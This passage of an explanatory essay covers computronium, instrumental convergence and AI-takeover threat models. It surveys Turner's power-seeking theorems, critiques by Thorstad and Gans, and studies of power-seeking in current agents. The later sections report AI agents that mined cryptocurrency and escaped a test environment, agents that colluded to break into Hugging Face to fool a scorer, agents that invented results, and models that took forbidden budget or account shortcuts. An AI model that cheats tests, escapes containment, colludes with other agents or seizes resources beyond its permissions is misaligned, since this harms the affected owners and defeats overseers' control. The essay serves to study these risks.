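# Computronium, human-made threats and extinction by misaligned AI

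## What would it mean to turn the Earth into computronium?

Computronium is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. People who write about AI risk use the word mostly in a scenario where an AI with goals its developers never intended gains control of the world. More computing power would help it reach those goals, so it takes the Earth apart for material to build computers, killing everyone on the planet.

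The scenario raises two questions. The first is whether such an AI would plausibly convert most of the Earth's matter or stop well short of that. The second is what danger AI adds, given that people already have nuclear weapons, can alter pathogens and are changing the climate.

### Where the word comes from

The usual origin story begins with Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published a paper on "programmable matter" in 1991. Ball (2014), in *programmable matter kicks off*, describes what they had in mind as many tiny computing objects, each able to sense its neighbours and rearrange itself, much like a cellular automaton. (The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn reached related ideas independently at about the same time.)

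A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which every cell follows the same simple rule, and the only other cells that affect it are those next to it. An example from Margolus's *Crystalline Computation* shows why physicists liked them. Each cell on a checkerboard holds a 0 or a 1, and it flips only if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a 1. The black squares update first, then the white ones. Although the rule contains nothing about waves, a gently sloping diagonal border between a region of 0s and a region of 1s moves exactly as the wave equation requires, and with its ends held fixed it vibrates without damping. A slab of identical little processors can therefore simulate a vibrating string or, with a different rule, a flowing liquid. Toffoli and Margolus built a machine for this kind of work, the CAM-8, which Toffoli's curriculum vitae (2021) describes as embodying the concept of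 programmable matter.

"Computronium" seems to have originally been a name for this sort of material. The word was in print before the 1991 paper, in a Science News feature of 17 February 1990 titled *Computronium* and subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates". It is unclear who coined the word.

By the end of the decade, interest had shifted from what the material could imitate to how much it could compute. Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be large crystalline arrays of identical elements, because identical elements are easier to control, design, build and test. He also wanted the elements to be invertible, so that each state of the machine determines the one before it. Such a machine never has to erase information, so in principle it avoids much of the heat that limits ordinary computers packed tightly in three dimensions. With elements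 the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk of this "computeronium" (his spelling) would have more memory and processing power than all the world's computers of the day combined. When someone on a mailing list asked Leitl (1998) whether he had coined the word for "optimized computational matters", Leitl replied by pasting in that passage.

In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, included the newer sense in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*. He defined computronium as matter transformed into an "optimized, maximally efficient computer", and added that what qualifies depends on the technology one assumes. A computer made of sliding molecular rods would probably be too primitive, because each working part uses hundreds or thousands of atoms; in more typical computronium, every atom would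 play a part in the computation. That December, in the mailing-list post *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, Yudkowsky (2001) changed the wording to "the maximum physically achievable efficiency". This version is slightly stricter, because the best computer that anyone can build at some stage may fall far short of the best that physics allows. Gildert's *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”* also uses the stricter definition, in which every atom does useful work and the material wastes as little energy as possible as heat. As the title suggests, Gildert doubts that such a material can be made.

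In *Computronium*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI risk, JoshuaFox (2012) defines the material as the best possible computing device "for that amount of matter" and discusses which goals would give an AI a reason to make it. He adds that turning all matter into a thinking machine might count as a success for people who value intelligence for its own sake, and he names Yudkowsky before 2001 among those who held such a view.

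The term "programmable matter" has since diverged from computronium and now usually means material that changes shape on command. Ball describes prototypes from Carnegie Mellon University that are squat cylinders about 44 mm across, edged with electromagnets, that crawl over one another. The hope was that millions of much smaller ones would some day form a coffee cup or a spanner. Nobody has made that, or the very different material that would compute at the limits of physics.

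The strict definition of computronium matters less for the fate of the Earth than one might expect. A planet covered in ordinary data centres would not meet Yudkowsky's standard, but it would still have no farmland.

### Misaligned AI, instrumental goals and takeover

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals conflict seriously with what its developers intended. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards under varying circumstances, and the word implies nothing about feelings. For example, a shop owner who wants a healthy business might pay her manager by the month's sales, and the manager might then talk customers into buying things they will regret. He may be very good at his job and have no grudge against the owner, but he is working towards something other than what she wanted. Misalignment means competently pursuing the wrong goal, so an AI that gives a wrong answer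 because it lacks the relevant knowledge is mistaken rather than misaligned.

An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps to reach other goals. The manager wants a bigger budget and the keys to the stockroom, and he would want them even if he were honest, since they help with nearly anything one might do with a shop. For an AI, the standard examples are energy, raw materials and computing power. In Yudkowsky's account, a "subgoal" is a step that the system predicts will lead to a further goal, and so on up to its final goal, and the step is worth taking only while that prediction holds. Someone who needs one more block to finish a tower does not take it from the bottom, because the tower would fall. JoshuaFox attaches the same kind of condition to computronium. Whether the final goal is a mathematical proof or a pile of paperclips, more computing power has to help, and building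 it must not use up matter, time or effort that would serve the goal better in some other way. The claim that an AI would have a use for more computers is therefore fairly modest, but the claim that it would go on having a use for them until it had consumed most of a planet needs a separate argument.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. It is like a shop owner finding that her manager has changed the locks and put the accounts in his own name, and that she can no longer dismiss him. She is still alive, and the shop still has customers. People might likewise live on after an AI takeover, comfortably or not, depending on what the AI systems did with their power. AI could also contribute to human extinction without a takeover, for instance by helping a small group of people design a pathogen.

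### Four claims about the Earth

Talk of "turning the Earth into computronium" tends to run together four claims of very different size. In order of how much matter they involve, they are:

1. Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable. AI-run mines, factories, power plants and computers multiply, whatever they are for, until people can no longer live alongside them.
2. Surface conversion. Machines cover most of the Earth's surface.
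3. Whole-planet conversion. Most of the Earth's mass becomes machines, which means taking the planet apart.
4. Conversion of the Solar System. Other planets, moons and asteroids become machines as well, perhaps as a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors that orbit the Sun and capture much of its output.

The widest gap on this list lies between steps 2 and 3, and a rough calculation gives its size. The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Suppose that machinery as dense as rock (3,000 kilograms per cubic metre) covers all of it, oceans included, to a depth of ten metres. The machinery then has a mass of

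5.1 × 10¹⁴ × 10 × 3,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms.

The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so this layer, which would bury every city and field, amounts to about 2.6 millionths of the planet's mass. To reach half of the Earth's mass, the machines would need almost 200,000 times as much material. Deeper mines could not supply it, because the entire crust, including the sea floor, makes up less than one per cent of the Earth's mass. Using "most of the Earth's matter" would therefore mean removing the crust and then most of the mantle beneath it, against the planet's gravity.

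People would be dead long before that. They need farmland, fresh water, breathable air, and surroundings cool enough for the body to shed its heat. Machines can do without most of these. If an industry that nobody could restrain kept growing without regard for these needs, it would take over farmland and irrigation water. It would also warm the planet, since practically all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it to space. At some point the harvests would fail or the climate would become unbearable. That is step 1, and most of the land might still be bare rock and desert when it happened. A few people could survive for a time in sealed shelters, but they would need power and supplies in a world that the machines controlled. By step 2 there would be nowhere left to put a shelter without the machines' permission, and by step 3 nobody would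 be left alive.

An AI might kill people even before step 1, while it was still taking over and had built little, to stop them from resisting.

The claim that most of the Earth's matter becomes computers is therefore much stronger than the claim that everyone dies, and the two need separate evidence. Taking the planet apart would certainly make it uninhabitable, so step 3 can't be more probable than step 1, but it can be much less probable. Someone could consistently think that a takeover would very probably lead to step 1 and still give step 3 a chance of one in ten, or one in a thousand. Proof that nobody could ever dismantle the Earth would rule out the computronium scenario but leave people in as much danger as before.

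The steps need not happen in order. Machines might spread from the Earth's surface to the asteroids and into orbit around the Sun while most of the Earth stays where it is. That would be step 4 without step 3, and it could still be fatal if the solar collectors blocked enough of the sunlight that crops depend on. The list also measures only how much matter the machines take up, but matter is computronium in the proper sense only if it is used for computing. An Earth full of rocket factories would satisfy step 2 with hardly any computronium, and it would be just as bad for the people who used to live there.

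### The human comparison

The fear that something might consume the living world is older than most of the argument about misaligned AI, and an earlier version of it involved unintelligent machines made by humans. Ball recounts that in 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler speculated about tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever material surrounds them, so that their numbers grow exponentially. The result became known as "grey goo", and Yudkowsky listed it in 2001 among the main risks that threaten to destroy humanity completely. Nobody has built such machines. But if people could one day accidentally cause an outcome like step 1 with a device that has no goals beyond copying itself, then misaligned AI is not the only imaginable route to it.

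The second question applies that thought to human-made threats that already exist. If people can destroy themselves with bombs or germs, or by wearing out the planet, then perhaps extinction by AI is one more threat of a familiar kind. Whether that is right depends partly on how many people the existing threats could kill.

Human extinction is the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that leaves survivors is not extinction, however terrible it is. More than eight billion people are alive today. A disaster that killed 99 in every 100 would leave over 80 million, more than the present population of France, and one that killed 999 in every 1,000 would leave about eight million, spread over many countries and climates. The survivors would have a chance to rebuild something, though they might dwindle instead. If their descendants died out much later from the after-effects, the original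 disaster would have caused extinction after all. In public argument, people often treat "could destroy civilisation" and "could kill everyone" as the same claim, but a weapon may well be capable of the first without coming near the second.

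## Why might an AI with an unrelated goal want the Earth's resources?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) repeats a textbook's version of the example, in which it might be rational for the machine to turn the whole planet and its inhabitants into computing resources. The machine wouldn't need to dislike people to do this, because the problem is hard, more processors improve the odds of solving it, and the Earth contains a lot of material for making them.

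In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out over six weeks with the company's model Claude, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic but expects an arduous journey before people understand the proof rigorously (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). The episode doesn't test Minsky's example, because Claude never had the option of seizing a planet, and its not doing so is poor evidence about what a system with that option would do. The proof does suggest that this problem needed far less than a planet's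 worth of computing, but a machine starting work on it could not have known that.

The better-known example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) quotes his 2003 version, in which an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. This AI uses computers only to help with planning, whereas Minsky's machine fills the planet with them because its goal is to find an answer.

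Gans, an economist, adds that making paperclips takes certain metals, so a paperclip AI with present technology would have no use for most of the planet. To use the rest, it would have to spend resources on research into other materials. In Gans's model, it keeps spending until one more unit spent on research yields just one more unit of usable material.

### The general claim

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) generalized from cases like these. Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

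Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would be useful for many goals. The second is that many agents would actually pursue it, which doesn't follow from the first because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The third is that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own. An argument that AI would cause human extinction needs something like this third claim. An argument that AI would turn the Earth into computronium also has to establish what the AI would do with a planet once it had one.

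### Why computing power might come first

Bostrom's thesis does not specify how much an AI would take, but according to one argument, it would take roughly the whole Earth.

An AI that has overcome human resistance and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, with no deadline, might make none for millions of years. If it built factories straight away, it would be using crude methods and a poor plan. A better plan might reach other stars, and finding one takes intelligence, which takes computers. The AI could build factories and computers side by side, but any material used in early factories would be committed to a plan it might soon improve on. It could also never completely rule out a rival AI able to wreck the project by outsmarting it. It would therefore keep adding computers until adding more would reduce the number of paperclips it could still make in the time left.

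Nothing in this reasoning depends on paperclips. If it works, any goal without a deadline has the same first stage, in which the Earth, or at least its surface, becomes a computer. (Whether a planet is a good place to put that many computers is partly a question about heat.)

The doubtful step in the argument is that the AI "goes on adding computers". For some tasks, more computing eventually stops helping. A perfect player of noughts and crosses gains nothing from a faster processor, and in chess no amount of thinking makes up for a large enough handicap. Calculating pi is different, because there are always more digits to find. Making paperclips seems to fall in between. Once the AI has found the best manufacturing process that physics allows, and a sound plan for spreading it, another data centre adds little and the same material would be more useful as a factory. A rival would justify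 some extra computing, but being unable to rule one out is a weak reason for turning an entire planet into computers.

This objection is a strong reason to doubt that an AI would ultimately turn the planet into computers. It is much less reassuring for people, because they could not farm a planet covered in factories either.

### The formal core, and what it leaves out

Underneath these arguments is a small piece of mathematics. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in every situation. Let V(π) be how well policy π serves the AI's goal, whatever that goal is. The best the AI can do is the highest V(π) among the policies open to it, which is how Turner and colleagues define optimal value. Now give the AI some new options, such as the use of more computers, and take none away. If Π is the old set of policies and Π′ is the larger set that contains it, then

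max V(π) over Π′ ≥ max V(π) over Π.

An AI that gains resources can still follow the policy that was best before, so its new best policy cannot be worse. This is true whether its goal is to prove theorems, make paperclips or save whales.

The result is also very weak, because it allows the two sides to be equal, in which case the extra options are worth nothing. More importantly, it assumes that getting those options takes no effort and carries no risk. In practice, computers take time and material to build, and their owners may object to losing them. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of proving a theorem with the machines it has, and would have a 60 per cent chance with ten times as many. To get them, it has to take them from people, who will switch it off permanently with probability p. Its chance of success is then 0.6 × (1 − p), which is higher than 0.4 only if p is less than one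 third, so the AI does better to take the machines only if people are unlikely to stop it.

Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to reach a compatible conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be of little use for predicting behavior, because ranking an agent's options by power can require knowing something about its goals. He finds the claim more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. The computronium scenario involves such an agent, since it begins after a takeover.

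### Turner's theorems

Turner and colleagues asked how often power would be useful to an agent whose goal is unspecified. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The rewards represent the agent's goal. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

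They define the power of a state s as the value that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They subtract the reward for s itself, over which the agent has no control, and rescale the result:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the optimal value and R(s) is the reward in s. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

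The theorems then compare reward functions by rearranging which states receive which rewards. If an agent can end up for good in any of three states, one of them shutdown, there are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to those states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two, so staying on is best in the other four. With a thousand possible end states and a thousand different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement in a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual score.

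The results cover optimal policies in finite environments whose options have the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings, and Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the analysis of power to policies within a limited margin of optimal. The results also assume that all arrangements of the rewards count equally, although developers try to choose good ones. The claim that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is a conjecture in the 2019 paper, not a theorem.

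Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour from the number of states it can reach. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland, but nobody believes this would work. The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would treat the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument about shutdown relied on that number.

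Thorstad also reports a doubt from Dmitri Gallow, the philosopher who wrote "Instrumental Divergence". Gallow agrees that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but argues that disempowering people might remove some of those options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

These are good objections to inferring what an unknown AI will do from a count of possible goals. They are weaker against the examples, where the goal is known. We don't need to count goals to see that a paperclip maximiser has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it would make no more paperclips afterwards.

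### Goals that can be satisfied

One possible remedy is to give the AI a goal it can finish, such as making exactly one million paperclips. In Gans's model, the AI takes everything only if it is stronger than everyone else and would still gain from more resources when it already had nearly all of them. If it can use only a limited amount, some resources remain for people.

As Gans recounts it, Bostrom replies that the AI could never be completely sure it had finished. It might have miscounted, so it would build computronium to check, and then more to check the checking. Suppose the first count leaves a one in a million chance of error and each better count divides that by a thousand. After five more counts the chance is one in 10²¹. A person would have stopped long before then, but an AI that cares only about the probability of success would continue, because it has no other use for the matter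 it would save. But even a tiny penalty for using matter would eventually outweigh the gain from another count. Bostrom's reply therefore works against a goal that limits the target but not the effort spent reaching it.

One could also limit the AI's effort by building a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 99 per cent chance of success. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since that plan may also be good enough. Similarly, a very lazy person with tireless genies might find it easiest to let them do everything. Satisficing therefore doesn't guarantee limited effort, but it doesn't follow that a satisficer would probably build a maximiser, since a great many ordinary plans would also be good enough.

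Yudkowsky also argues that AI companies would not settle for an easily satisfied AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. Developers want systems that persist with hard problems because those are the ones that sell, and an easygoing system doesn't prevent someone else from building a relentless one. This argument has some force, especially the last point, because satisficing would protect people only if every AI capable of a takeover were a satisficer or something else stopped those that were not. But a system can persist with a hard task and still stop when the task is done. Customers also want the work finished at a reasonable cost, and a system that used a thousand times the necessary computing power would lose them money. Experiments are needed to find out how far present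 systems respect such limits.

### Impatience

An AI might also discount the future, valuing a paperclip next year less than one today. That weakens the case for spending a long time on computers first, but a large enough gain can still justify waiting. Suppose the AI can make a batch of paperclips from the Earth now, or wait and make 333,000 times as many, which is about the ratio of the Sun's mass to the Earth's. If it values each year's paperclips at 95 per cent of the previous year's, waiting up to about 248 years is better than making them now. If it halves their value every year, waiting is still better for up to 18 years.

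The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and at either discount rate, paperclips made there would be worth practically nothing to the AI today. Discounting can therefore rule out the version of the argument in which the AI thinks for millions of years. It may not protect the Earth, because an impatient AI could use the Earth's resources right away.

### Trouble with one's own machines

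A planet-sized computer would have many parts, and some might end up working towards a different goal. Gans builds an economic model around a related worry. In its "jungle" economy, stronger agents take what weaker ones own, and the paperclip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would seize its resources too. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off. It can safely switch on research specialists, which can't take its resources. It therefore has to get its resources by voluntary trade, and its existence leaves people no worse off.

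Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could design a specialist that hands over everything it gathers. The specialist could never be sure that nobody would need it again, so it would have a reason to stay on and keep gathering power. The paperclip AI would therefore have the same difficulty controlling the specialist that people have controlling AI.

Gans acknowledges that the result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal. Such an AI needs no independent specialist, so the paperclip apocalypse is possible again. The argument also has a simpler gap, because adding more computers that run the same program need not create an agent with a new goal. After a takeover, the AI also already has the power that the specialist was supposed to win. The model is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's lazy AI, which would have to trust its genie. An AI could guard against faulty parts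 with duplicates and constant checking, but that would take more hardware.

### How single-minded would the goal have to be?

The paperclip maximiser has only one goal by definition, and much of the disagreement is about whether a real AI would resemble it. Thorstad observes that an AI which placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but no threat to anyone. An AI would sacrifice humanity only if it gave far too little weight to what happens to people, or valued something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed their loss. He grants that training can produce unintended goals. One simple game-playing agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he argues that no known case comes close to the degree of misalignment that the catastrophe requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

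Yudkowsky also expects trained systems to have messy goals, perhaps with a hundred pieces, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that if even one piece can always do slightly better with a little more energy, the AI will want all the energy it can get. Concern for other people is missing from this argument. In his bank example, Thorstad has many goals, but the ones that keep him out of the vault are about other people. An AI might hold back if it gave enough weight to people, but a hundred goals about paperclips, prime numbers and green tea would give it no such reason.

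## Do today's AI systems pursue resources without limit?

None of the experiments and incidents below shows an AI system gathering resources without limit. Several show systems taking money, computing power or access that their instructions prohibited, usually because they could not otherwise finish a task. The computronium scenario, by contrast, requires an AI that keeps taking more long after any ordinary task would be finished. Evidence from present systems can show whether agents seek power at all, but little about Thorstad's strongest claim, that agents would permanently disempower humanity.

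The evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model that can run programs or use websites to carry out a task is usually called an agent.

### What models write when a prompt invites scheming

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. This stage of training is a natural place to look for a drive for resources, if training ever produces one. The paper's benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people.

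In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to sixteen versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behaviour being tested.

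| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour (of 76) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell well below its starting level. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4 per cent compared with 35.5 per cent after the imitation stage. The height of the peak is doubtful, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200. The two agreed on 88 per cent of the final model's answers.

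These results count against the idea that more reinforcement learning always brings more power-seeking, but the design of the tasks means they can't show much else. In one task, the model is helping to run a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks whether it would consider "any indirect or subtle approaches" to handling disruption. The wording strongly hints at a yes, the answer has no consequences, and a model that says no may only have learned what a good answer looks like. Alparslan and colleagues also note that a program that checks mathematics gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources. Training on long jobs where extra money or computers help might have a different effect.

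### Keeping a quantity at its target

A bounded goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, protects the Earth only if the AI treats it as bounded. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with simple number games. In one, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. After every step the model saw its score, which fell if the quantity was too high or too low. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, played each game ten times for 100 steps.

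Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well for a while and then began pushing one quantity ever higher. In one game, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to a quantity that was already about 300 above its target, then 20, then 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325. The quantity finished almost 11,000 units above the target.

In another game, the models divided ten units per step between two goods. Each good was worth less the more of it they already had, so a roughly even split was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku raised the first good's share one unit at a time, from four units to all ten by step 11, and ended with 1,076 units of one good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the two goods improved results considerably, but in one game GPT-4o mini still went from an even split to giving all ten units to one good within six steps.

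The failures that *BioBlue* likens to a runaway optimiser may be less purposeful than that comparison implies. The sequences "four, five, six, seven, eight, nine" and "15, 20, 25" look like counting, and language models are very good at continuing a pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer this as one possible explanation, along with a tendency to fall back on maximising when a task becomes confusing. A related post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, leaves open whether the cause is a lack of ability or a deeper bias. It also cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which every model failed in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery schedule.

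A paperclip maximiser takes more because more serves its goal, but these models took more while their scores got worse. An AI that failed in this way would be a poor candidate for taking over the world. The games do show that a model can act without limit even when its goal includes one. The published examples illustrate failures without giving overall rates, so it is hard to judge how often this happens, and both models date from 2024.

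### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The incident that most resembles the theory involves ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built and described in *Let It Flow* (2025). It was designed for tasks in which a model has to act, look at the result and try again. During training, it tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means using processors to earn digital coins. The developers found that unexpected behaviour had emerged "without any explicit instruction", according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* reports that they noticed because a firewall flagged unusual traffic, some of it typical of mining. The agent had also got outside the environment meant to contain it, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent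 broke out of its testing environment*.

Reinforcement learning involves trying out many sequences of actions, and Tom's Hardware gives this exploration as the suspected cause of ROME's cryptocurrency mining. Mining is a well-known use of powerful processors, so an agent that tries enough commands on a machine full of them may start mining by chance. Computing power and money are standard examples of instrumental goals, but the mining would be instrumental only if it helped with something else, and it is not obvious how coins would help an agent finish a programming exercise. Evidence that ROME had planned to buy more processors with the coins would make the case for an instrumental goal much stronger.

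### What the Hugging Face attackers were after

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an independent organisation that tests AI systems.)

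The test asked each agent to exploit a specific flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right data without using the flaw. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it, but the agents had read a paper about the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the data. They spent days looking for a way to fool that check. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

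The agents were therefore trying to get a passing score. They acquired resources, including the use of someone else's rented cloud environment, to help them cheat on the test. This was instrumental behaviour, and it went much further than anyone at OpenAI had wanted.

It also somewhat resembles Bostrom's paperclip AI that keeps checking its count, but the agents had an ordinary reason for their doubt, because a stricter scorer could easily have existed.

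Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit well with the idea that each was gathering power for its own ends. Several risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest in the attack after finding no connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test, although this may only be because its run ended soon afterwards. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process shut them down, so nobody saw whether they would have stopped by themselves after securing a passing score.

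The agents' reasoning is less reassuring about their concern for other people. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. They expected the results to be useful for cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Refusal was possible but uncommon. One agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Another, which had played a large part in the attack, vetoed a plan to trick people into giving the agents access.

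Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot. It is a warning about what agents will do to complete a task and what they can do together, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do with much more power. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

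Agents have ignored what people wanted in other cases too. The technology news site The Decoder describes a count of 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and invented results. Such cases are worrying, but many have little to do with resources. An agent that invents a result is trying to appear finished with less work, which is almost the opposite of building more computers to get a better answer.

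### When do agents take what isn't theirs?

An incident doesn't show what an agent would have done in slightly different circumstances. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied the circumstances deliberately. It gave ten models seven workplace computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a job to a set of processors before a deadline and can use an account with more access than the one assigned to it. Each task had eight versions, two of which allowed the shortcut, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

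The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. Of the seven tasks, the processor task is the closest to an AI seeking more computing power. It and three other tasks together produced only 13 cases.

The biggest influence was whether models had another way to finish the task. In the basic version, they took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official procedure could not work, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference. In the two versions where the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task, but in only one when it didn't. This is what one would expect from systems that take resources to complete a task, and it is hard to reconcile with a general drive to acquire resources.

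In one run where the official procedure could not work, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and broke the rule by taking exactly that amount from another team. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. That GLM-5.1 took only what it needed is weak evidence of restraint, because taking more would have gained it nothing. A better test would give the agent a goal with no natural end, such as earning as much as possible, and a rule that limits what it may take.

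In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, the shortcut appeared in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck.

Other tests have found much higher rates of rule-breaking. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight models working on economic tasks broke constraints at rates from 8.5 per cent (GLM-5) to 40.6 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). Breaking a financial constraint is not the same as seeking resources, but the gap is a good reason not to treat 5.1 per cent as a general rate of bad behaviour, since the result depends heavily on the models and tasks tested.

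The clean records also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 168 runs without taking the shortcut. If the runs were independent, a model that took it 1.8 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of such a record. At that rate, a company that ran an agent millions of times would see the behaviour often. The tasks were also short, and the most they offered was another team's budget or a better computer account. A model that leaves those alone might do the same when far more is at stake, or it might break the rules for a large enough gain.

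## How much computing could the Earth support?

An unstoppable AI that wanted unlimited computing power would still need materials, energy and cooling for its computers. It would have a reason to dig up the whole planet if it ran short of materials first, but if energy or cooling ran short first, most of the Earth's mass would be of little use to it.

### The most a kilogram could compute

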